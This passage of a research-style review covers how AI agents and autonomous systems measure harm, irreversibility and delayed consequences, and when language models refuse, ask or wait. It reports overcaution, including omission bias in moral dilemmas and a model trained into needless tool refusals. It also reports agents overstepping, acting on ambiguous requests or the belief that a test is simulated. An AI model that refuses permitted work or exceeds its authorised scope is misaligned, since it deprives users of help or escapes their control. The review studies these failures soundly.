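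Beckers and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead. Because the manufacturer allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, the car steers into a safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob. He is injured, though less severely than he would have been in a collision with the vehicle. If the default is that Bob is not injured, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can reply that the car did not "strictly" harm him, a term Beckers and colleagues reserve for cases in which the alternative would not have been even worse. Bob answers that the car had a third option, to alert him, and that he would have steered around the vehicle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict therefore depends on both the default and the options included in the model.

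### When a system fails to prevent an injury

Suppose a doctor leaves 1,000 patients with the disease untreated. Of the 500 who die, treatment 1 would have saved 300. If the default action is to give treatment 1, leaving a patient untreated has an expected harm of 0.3. If the default is no treatment, the harm is zero, because the action and the default are the same. Richens and colleagues use the first default for a doctor whose guidelines require the treatment, and the second for a passing bystander.

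The same reasoning applies to machines that could have prevented an injury and did not.

| What happens | No harm if the default is | Harm if the default is |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot passes a puddle without reporting it, and someone slips | Robots only deliver packages | Robots report hazards they detect |
| An insulin pump keeps its rate while the patient's blood sugar rises | The rate stays as set | The pump keeps blood sugar in a safe range |
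| A car drives on and hits someone in the road | The car keeps its speed | The car brakes for people |

A default utility gives the same answers if it matches what people can expect in each case. For example, a person who slips on a wet floor is worse off than the default if he could expect a warning, but not otherwise.

Measuring harm against a default utility can give a different result from measuring it against a default action when several parties are involved. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who robs Bob and would not have dared to if Alice had given Bob her golf clubs. The thief clearly harmed Bob, so the default utility has to be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery, but this implies that Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her clubs. Similarly, if a human driver hits a cyclist whom a parked driverless car could have warned with its horn, a default of "uninjured" makes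 both the driver and the parked car responsible for harm. With default actions, an analyst can expect the driver to give way without expecting parked cars to sound their horns. Beckers and colleagues could choose a separate default utility for each party, but that choice would depend on the parties' duties, much as the choice of a default action does.

The choice of default also changes how many patients each treatment counts as harming. If the default is survival and all three options are open, each treatment harms 160 patients in 1,000 under Beckers and colleagues' definition, because 160 of those who die after receiving it would have survived with one of the other options. If the default for each patient is what would have happened without treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 100, as in Richens and colleagues' calculation.

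### Who should set the default

Both teams leave the choice of default to whoever applies their definition, and both regard this as an advantage. Richens and colleagues draw an analogy with a drug trial, where nobody can say how effective a treatment is without naming what it is compared with. No single default suits every case. Beckers and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree about defaults, for example over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life. They argue that an explicit default at least shows people what they disagree about.

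Designers also have to build in some default, even if only implicitly. *RLVP* advises penalising an agent only for what it does, which in effect makes inaction the default. That may be sensible in training, where the task reward still gives the agent a reason to act, but it would be a poor rule for judging an insulin pump, which can harm a patient by failing to deliver a dose.

The main argument against letting designers choose the default is that they could choose one under which their system's actions don't count as harm. If a pump's manufacturer made the current rate the default, the pump would never count as causing harm by keeping that rate. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital whose software overlooks an operable brain tumour. The patient's family compares his death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved, while the hospital wants to compare it only with outcomes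 that were possible under its policy of using the software. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' method gives the analyst too much freedom, but the same objection applies to their own default utility.

Designers would probably do better to take the default from an existing duty outside the company, such as traffic law or a clinical guideline, and to fix it before anyone has been hurt. Comparing an action with even a good guideline can miss some harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, the comparison shows no harm, although the drug has hurt her. Richens and colleagues reply that one should then compare the drug with no treatment. A developer can report both the harm done by the drug and the harm done by departing from the guidelines.

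A new kind of machine may have no established duties. For example, no law or custom yet settles whether a delivery robot should report a puddle. The people who use the building could decide, as the users of the York building did when they kept the robots out of stairways and toilets.

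## Harm that comes later or cannot be undone

A system can compare outcomes only as far ahead as it predicts, whatever baseline it uses. If an action causes harm after that point, the action will look harmless to the system.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated produce wholesaler that a language-model agent runs for 90 days. If the agent's deliveries to a restaurant fall 10% short for three weeks, the restaurant cuts its later orders by two-thirds. The agent can prevent this by buying the missing produce locally, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

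Suppose a restaurant orders $1,000 of produce a day from a wholesaler, which pays $800 for it, and $100 of produce is missing from each day's order for three weeks. Buying the missing produce locally would lose the wholesaler about $103 a day, while leaving the orders short would cost it $5 a day in compensation and so save about $2,100 over the three weeks. But if the restaurant then cuts its orders, the wholesaler loses $133 of profit a day, and the saving is gone after another 15 days. An agent that looks less than about five weeks ahead will therefore leave the orders short.

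Looking further ahead helps only if the predictions remain accurate. If a forward model is right 99% of the time at each step and never corrects its errors, it will be right about the hundredth step only 37% of the time.

### The door and the vase

To catch delayed harm, designers who use the stepwise baseline also simulate what would follow each action if the agent then did nothing.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this is still not enough. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

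Suppose the agent loses 5 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. When it opens the door, the simulation predicts that the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the agent loses the 5 points immediately. It would not get them back by closing the door, and would lose another point, so it leaves the door open. Penalizing gains as well as losses, as AUP does, would probably make this worse, because the agent could also lose points for saving the vase.

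Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in earlier work, but here they recommend running the baseline from the start of the task. In that baseline, the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact. With this baseline, the agent loses 5 points for leaving the door open and 1 for closing it, so it closes the door.

However, this remedy brings back the incentive to undo the task, as when an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent at every step while the vase is intact, instead of once for rescuing it. This works only if the reward is larger than the penalty. If an intact vase brings a penalty of 2 points a step, as in the earlier example, and a reward of only 1, the agent would still do better by putting the vase back.

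Chance events cause another difficulty. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. The outcome with the agent should be compared with what would have happened on this occasion without it, not with an average over all occasions. A simulator can replay the same chance events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues do not know how to do this outside simulation. The problem probably grows with time, since a robot that has worked for a month needs a prediction of how that month would have gone without it.

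### Small risks that add up

A system that judges each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over many actions. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm and the system repeats it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harm is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

To keep the total below 1%, the designer would have to reduce the risk of each action to about 1 in 100,000.

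The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the harm comes from a manufacturing fault in 1 robot in 1,000, any given robot has only a 0.1% chance of causing harm, however many trips it makes, but a faulty robot may cause harm on every trip.

A single irreversible harm can end a system's work. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) studies simulated robots that practise without anyone to reset them after a mistake. If the chance of an irreversible mistake never falls below some fixed level above zero, such a robot will eventually make one. In one test, a robot arm pushed objects around a table. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object on the floor, out of reach, rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before but none was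 lost.

In long tasks, the risk of each step can also depend on the steps before it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, describes how a robot can seem competent at every step while hidden risk accumulates. For example, a robot might stack ten crates, each 4 millimetres further left than the one below. Every placement is within a tolerance of 5 millimetres, but the top crate ends up 36 millimetres out of line, and the next one may bring down the stack. A monitor would have to measure the whole stack to detect the problem. The survey counts losing the ability to recover as a safety failure, even if nothing has broken yet. It also found a shortage of safety benchmarks for this kind of work, so nobody can yet say how often risk builds up this way.

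*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists among its countermeasures a risk budget, which limits the total risk a system may take during a task. If the limit is 1% and the first half of the task has used up 0.8%, the system has to choose safer actions or stop. According to the survey, such monitoring can slow a system down. A risk budget also depends on accurate estimates of the risk of each action, and the crate-stacking robot would have estimated almost no risk for each placement.

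### Effects that pass through other systems

An autonomous system's action can also cause harm through other systems that its designer does not control. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical company chatbot for mental health support. An employee writes that she is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot responds with a crisis plan, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress.

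Each part may have worked as its developers intended. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports a crisis for 1% of messages when it reads them alone, but for 10% when the database has added messages about work. Its developers would find the 1% in their tests. The company that runs the database might never learn how the classifier used the messages. Neumann and Singh point out that each organisation can usually see and control only its own part, and they want auditors to examine how the parts interact. Their argument is convincing, but they don't measure how often effects build up like this. Some combinations could also reduce errors, for instance if a person read every report before the company filed it.

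### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a simple calculation of expected benefit overstates the value of an irreversible decision, because it leaves out the lost chance to use what the decision-maker might learn later. They were writing about the development of natural areas, but the argument also applies to an agent that is about to delete data.

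Suppose deleting some data saves 10 units, but loses 100 if someone turns out to need them, which has a 5% chance. Deleting them now is worth, on average:

$$10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 5$$

If the agent waits a day, at a cost of 1 unit, it will find out whether anyone needs the data, and can then delete them only if nobody does:

$$0.95 \times 10 - 1 = 8.5$$

Waiting is therefore better by 3.5 units, although deleting the data now also has a positive expected value. If $p$ is the chance that someone needs the data, deleting now is worth $10 - 100p$ and waiting is worth $9 - 10p$. Deleting now is better only when $p$ is below 1 in 90, or about 1.1%. An agent that only checked whether deletion had a positive expected value would delete the data whenever $p$ was below 10%, so between 1.1% and 10% it would act too soon.

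The delay is worthwhile only if the agent is likely to learn something, as with waiting for one more sensor reading. In this example, waiting a day has to reveal at least 22% of the cases in which someone needs the data.

A backup makes waiting less advantageous. If restoring the data reduces the loss from 100 units to 20, deleting now is worth 9 and waiting is still worth 8.5, so the agent should delete the data now.

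But a backup does not always make an action reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can put that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Even restoring the earlier state exactly can do harm. In one experiment, someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the old copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept both people's text when they had changed separate paragraphs, but a person had to decide how to resolve overlapping changes.

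People also disagree about what counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 536 software tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again mostly by approving AI suggestions, his ratings matched the original ones for only 75, and he rated 67 as harder to undo.

*POLAR* (2026) scores an action by searching for other actions that would reverse it or make up for it. Compensation counts for less than a full reversal, and either counts only while its conditions are met. Cancelling a hotel booking for a 20% fee might score 0.8 before the deadline and 0 after it. An agent that needs to keep its options open should therefore check the deadline before it books.

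### Learning which actions are irreversible

A robot in a new building has no list of tools with ratings, so it has to learn which of its actions are irreversible. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found that an agent can learn this from the order of events. They take pairs of observations from recordings of an agent's behaviour and train a neural network to predict which came first, so nobody has to label any action as irreversible. A broken glass always comes after an intact one, so the network becomes very confident about that pair. If a robot often drives back and forth between two rooms, either room may come first, and the network's confidence stays low. An agent can then avoid an action when the network is very confident that the resulting state comes after the current one.

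The method treats an action as irreversible if the agent never reversed it in the recordings. If a robot opened doors but never closed one, an open door would look as permanent as a broken glass. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, identify two more weaknesses. The network compares only events that are close together, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. The agent also uses a single threshold for all its actions, which designers have to adjust for each environment. Their own method estimates how often the agent actually returns to an earlier state within a set number of steps. This is more direct evidence, but the agent may have to cause some irreversible damage to collect it.

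Shaik and Venkataraman add that once an object lies still on the floor, the order of events is no help in judging whether the robot can pick it up, because each observation is the same as the last either way. In a simulator, they can test this by saving the state, searching for a way back and then restoring it. They used the results to train a network that takes control when the chance of getting back becomes too low.

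In a navigation task with a small trap, this network reduced the share of runs that ended in the trap from 63% to zero. With a larger trap, the share fell from 85% to 21%, but the robot never reached its goal. On the table, the network predicted falls very accurately but prevented almost none, because the objects were already sliding towards the edge and the arm could not reach around to stop them. A warning there is useful only if it comes before the push or if someone is nearby to help. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned estimate of reversibility to let a robot call a person when it is probably stuck.

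### When waiting is irreversible

The case for waiting assumes that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Suppose the data in the deletion example include customers' passwords on a public server, and each day there is a 10% chance that someone copies them, causing 100 units of harm. Waiting a day now adds 10 units of expected harm, which lowers its value to −1.5, so deleting the data at once is better. Taking the server offline is better still, because it stops the copying and leaves time to find out whether anyone needs the data. When a reversible action can stop the harm, it is often the best choice.

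When a stroke is cutting off blood to part of a patient's brain, both treating and waiting may lead to harm that cannot be undone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of patients are left disabled without a certain drug and 30% with it, and that the drug causes serious bleeding in another 3%. A rule against irreversible actions would forbid the drug because of the bleeding, even though 33% of treated patients suffer lasting harm compared with 50% of untreated ones. Suppose also that a scan before treatment could prevent all the bleeding, but each hour of delay leaves another 5% of patients disabled. An hour-long scan would raise the total harmed to 35%, so the doctor should treat at once. A 20-minute scan would lower it to about 32%, so the doctor should scan first.

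Agents can fail to act in time even when they have noticed the problem. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, nine language models ran the wholesaler for 323 periods in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these, the agent wrote that customers were ordering less because of its own shortfalls. It extended protection to all its customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of those 69. The count leaves out agents that had set up protection in the first two days, so it understates how many customers were protected. Still, it suggests that noticing a delayed harm often changes little about what an agent does.

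Two of the models often wrote that they should order more stock but did not do so. Replaying those periods with the orders placed raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. These results come from a company's simulator, and lost orders are a much milder harm than a stroke. Training a smaller model on the simulator cut how often it withdrew protection from 5.8 to 1.0 times per period, while its ability to recognise unrecorded demand hardly changed. It is less clear that the training increased profit, because steady protection was expensive when the agent had ordered too little stock.

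A rule against irreversible actions also fails when the task requires one. As in the earlier box test, if an agent cannot return to its starting state whatever it does, it loses nothing more by wedging the box in a corner.

Krakovna and colleagues instead reward the agent for keeping many possible future tasks achievable, so it still loses reward for wedging a box. This prevented every side effect in the three tests where they could calculate the values exactly. In a larger test, where the agent had to learn approximate values, it caused about one side effect per run instead of three.

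Without a baseline, however, this agent also took the customer's sushi, like the earlier agents with a starting-state baseline. Comparing it with an agent that does nothing removed the incentive to take the sushi, but under the same comparison, a medical device would receive no penalty for doing nothing while a patient's condition became irreversible.

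## When language models refuse, ask or wait

A penalty for side effects can make an agent too passive, and language models may lean towards inaction even without one. Psychologists have long studied this tendency in people and call it omission bias, which means judging harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm done by not acting.

### How models answer moral dilemmas

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tests whether models share this bias by putting 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were taking part in the study. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

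In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When the dilemmas set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than the participants. In the preprint, Cheung and colleagues report the same bias in a second study with 490 people. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", regardless of what "no" meant in the question.

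A model with this tendency might answer "no" both when asked whether a nurse should report an error and when asked whether she should keep quiet about it. A user could then get either piece of advice by reversing the question. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people did not show this tendency.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. This criticism applies less to Cheung and colleagues, who examined the effect of wording themselves, but a percentage obtained with a single wording deserves little trust.

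### A larger test with newer models

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 218 dilemmas and 13 models. Each dilemma comes in two versions with the same possible outcomes. Suppose a patient may need risky surgery. In one version, the surgery will happen only if the model arranges it, and in the other it will go ahead unless the model cancels it. A model that favours surgery should answer "yes" to arranging it and "no" to cancelling it. A model that answers "no" both times never intervenes, so the patient has surgery in the second version but not the first. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias, and they call answering "yes" both times action bias.

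| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The bias was usually weaker in larger models. In the Llama family, it fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly erred towards intervening instead. Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o leaned slightly that way too, though the difference could be due to chance. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the results may not apply to the ones companies use now.

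A more serious weakness of the design is that inaction is always the "no" answer, so the test cannot separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying "no", which Cheung and colleagues had found to be two different biases. A model that answered "no" to every question would score 100% for omission bias, whatever the dilemmas were. GPT-4o, the only model without this habit in the earlier study, also had the lowest score of the 13 here. This is consistent with the scores partly measuring the habit, although one model is weak evidence. Asking some questions the other way round, such as "Will you let the surgery go ahead?", would show whether they do.

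The dilemmas are also unusually hard. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each one from five philosophical positions, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and kept only those where the positions led to opposite choices. The eight models in their main test showed omission bias on 30% of these dilemmas, but only 17% of a random sample that included easier ones.

In the main test, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When Lee and colleagues told them to think step by step, the average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%. About half of the reduction was therefore a switch to the opposite error. Telling the models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised omission bias to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with "no" then finds reasons to keep that answer.

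Stating a moral principle first helped most of the models, but it raised the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from 49% to 90%. A company that wants to use such a prompt has to test it on its own model.

It is also uncertain whether developers should remove the bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people often use such shortcuts successfully, and that one should judge a bias by how well it works in practice. If an agent often misreads its situation, a bias towards inaction could prevent more harm than it causes.

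### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models and is used in training them. It states that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and treats too much caution as a risk just as real as doing harm. Failing to help, it adds, usually has a downside, though sometimes one worth accepting.

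OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the assistant and the user to agree on a scope of autonomy before a long task, including which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause to ask. In one example, an assistant confirms the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline before booking a trip to London.

Within the scope, the assistant should minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones". If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup, doing a trial run and recording what it has done. If it cannot finish the task within the scope, it has to tell the user and ask for approval. It may not go beyond the scope even when that seems to benefit the user.

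OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date these rules to September 2025. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 editions mention no change to them.

The two companies differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't cover every situation, and keep rules for certain cases, such as when mistakes would be very serious. OpenAI wants the scope written down as a record of permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that other software can enforce it. A program can easily check whether an agent has spent more than $4,000, but not whether it has been too cautious. But when something happens that neither side thought of, a written scope is little help except to make the agent stop and ask.

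Both companies require a model to respect an order to stop. If an assistant has delegated work, OpenAI also requires it to make sure its sub-agents stop.

One of OpenAI's rules addresses the mistake Claude Mythos 5 made when it decided that the internet was simulated. Under it, an assistant should "act as if side effects will manifest in reality", even if it is probably in a test. But the rule has an exception for explicit instructions to the contrary, such as Anthropic's false statement to its models, so an agent following it could have made the same mistake.

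These documents describe intentions, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to them.

### Halfway through a database migration

Suppose an online shop has an agent move its customers' addresses in batches from an old database table to a new one, then delete the old table. After the agent moves a customer's address, the shop's website records any change to it only in the new table.

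Halfway through, the agent finds that a program for printing delivery labels still reads the old table. Nobody had mentioned this program. The agent cannot tell whether the shop still uses it and puts the chance at 50%. The table below gives invented figures for the harm of each choice.

| Choice | If the shop uses the program | If it does not | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue and delete the old table | 100 units, because deliveries stop | 0 | 50 |
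| Stop and leave everything as it is | 7 units a day | 1 unit a day | 4 a day |
| Roll back to the old table | 10 units | 10 units | 10 |
| Ask, and wait for an answer | 1 unit, plus 7 a day | 1 unit, plus 1 a day | 1, plus 4 a day |

Stopping does harm because the two tables no longer match. If a customer changes her address after the agent has moved her record, the label program will send her parcel to the old address. The shop's staff also have to maintain two tables, which does 1 unit of harm a day whether or not anyone uses the program. If the agent stops without telling anyone and nobody notices for two weeks, the expected harm is 56 units, more than if it had carried on and deleted the table.

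Rolling back carries a loss of 10 units, mostly because someone has to repeat the work later. The old table would be missing every address change made since the start, so the agent first has to copy those changes into it.

An agent that asks must also choose what state to leave the database in while it waits. If it leaves the tables as they are and gets an answer within an hour, the expected harm is little more than 1 unit. After two days it is 9 units, and after three it is 13, which is worse than rolling back. An agent that expects a reply within about two days should therefore ask and wait. If the shop has closed for a week's holiday, the agent should roll back before asking.

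The agent could do better by copying each new address back into the old table while it waits. Labels would then be correct, and the expected harm would fall to 1 unit plus 1 a day, so the agent could wait nine days before rolling back became the better choice. But this may require changing the website's software, which the user might not have authorised. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent would need approval for that change too, even though it would reduce the harm. The user could avoid the need for further approval by stating in the original scope what the agent may do if it has to pause.

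OpenAI also requires every scope to have a shutdown timer, after which the assistant takes no further action until someone confirms a new scope. This sensibly limits an agent that has gone wrong, but here the timer could run out while the tables don't match. OpenAI partly allows for this by asking the assistant to plan for an abrupt shutdown before it does anything irreversible, but the shop's agent caused the mismatch with reversible steps. It would be safer to treat the timer as a deadline for the agent to bring the system into a state that can be left alone.

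Pausing can also cause problems if the connection fails during a batch, because the agent may not know whether the database carried out its last command. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Li (2026), who found that leading agents repeated a change in 56% to 74% of cases where the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. In the shop, this could give customers duplicate records. The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each change so the database can ignore a repeat. Li reports that such keys reduced repeated changes from 28% to 4%, presumably in a different set of tests.

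The best time for the agent to ask was before the first batch. A search for programs that read the old table might also have taken 1 unit then, and nothing would have got worse while the agent waited for an answer. If it had then declined the task, the shop would have been where it started. Once the agent has moved half the customers, stopping no longer leaves the shop where it started.

### How often agents refuse or ask

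Models that prefer inaction in a questionnaire may behave differently when they have tools. SABENCH's agents often acted on ambiguous requests despite instructions to ask.

Kovalenko and Redchych's small models did no better with ambiguous names, although their instructions also included a rule to ask when required information was missing. The researchers cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who trace this kind of guessing to how language models learn. Models are trained to predict the next piece of text, so they learn to fill gaps rather than point them out. Qian and colleagues (2024) found that agents need explicit examples of clarifying questions to learn to recognise a vague request.

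Training can also produce needless refusals. Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model partly on public examples of tool use, some of which showed an assistant declining a request. They tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right tool correctly. On one group of tests, its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4% because it had learned not to call tools. When they removed the refusals from the training examples, accuracy recovered to 84.8%.

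The model that refused too often had looked perfect on the researchers' own office tasks. A developer who tested an agent only on tasks like those in its training could easily release it without noticing the problem.

Removing the refusals from the training data made the model worse at declining requests that no available tool could serve. Adding examples in which a tool almost fitted the request restored this ability, but that version paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation more often. Each change corrected one error and increased another, much as moving the threshold for a car's emergency braking does.

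These results come from small models, so they do not show how often large commercial models refuse needlessly. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends", but its release note gives no figures.

A useful test has to penalise unnecessary questions as well as unwarranted action. If it rewarded only asking, an agent could pass by asking about everything. When2Call (2025) avoids this by making a model choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and declining.

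### The case for restraint

One argument for making restraint the default is that many copies of a model can make the same mistake. Suppose an employee does 10 tasks a day and misreads a certain kind of instruction once in every 1,000 tasks. She will make this mistake about once every 100 working days, and a colleague may correct her after the first time. A model with the same weakness that does a million tasks a day will make it about 1,000 times on the first day. Needless questions would take up some of the users' time, but mistaken deletions may permanently destroy some users' data.

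But many copies can also be too cautious at once, as Waymo's cars were during the San Francisco power cut. The argument therefore supports restraint only where a needless pause does much less harm than a wrong action.

A stronger argument is that an agent often has less information than the people it works for. The shop's agent could read the label program's code, but an employee may remember that the shop replaced the program last month. Askell and Carlsmith likewise give models' limited understanding of context as one reason people must be able to oversee and stop them. Asking is most useful when a person already knows the missing fact and can state it in one sentence.

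The person also has the authority to decide. It is up to the shop's owner whether to accept a day of wrong labels to finish the migration before a sale, and knowing more about the database would not entitle the agent to make that choice for her.

### The case against

The main objection to a default of restraint is that it treats every pause alike. When an agent refuses a request, the user usually only misses a benefit. If it abandons a migration halfway, she may be worse off than if she had never asked, which counts as harm even when the baseline is inaction. The case for restraint is therefore much stronger before a task starts than partway through.

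Delay can also do harm before the agent has changed anything, as in the earlier example of passwords on a public server. Whoever sets the agent's scope could authorise a few reversible emergency measures in advance, such as taking the server offline.

Another problem is that too many requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. OpenAI warns of this without citing measurements, but the effect could easily outweigh the benefit of asking more often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. If it asks about all of them and the user reads only 10% of the requests properly, the user will catch about 2 of the harmful actions. If it asks only about the 100 riskiest actions, which include 15 of the harmful ones, and the user reads 80% of those requests properly, the user will catch about 12.

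Having an agent ask staff to approve risky actions works only if the agent can tell which actions are risky, or if labels on its tools identify them. A company would still need to know whether its staff read the requests. It could find out by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful reader would reject, and counting how many people approve it.
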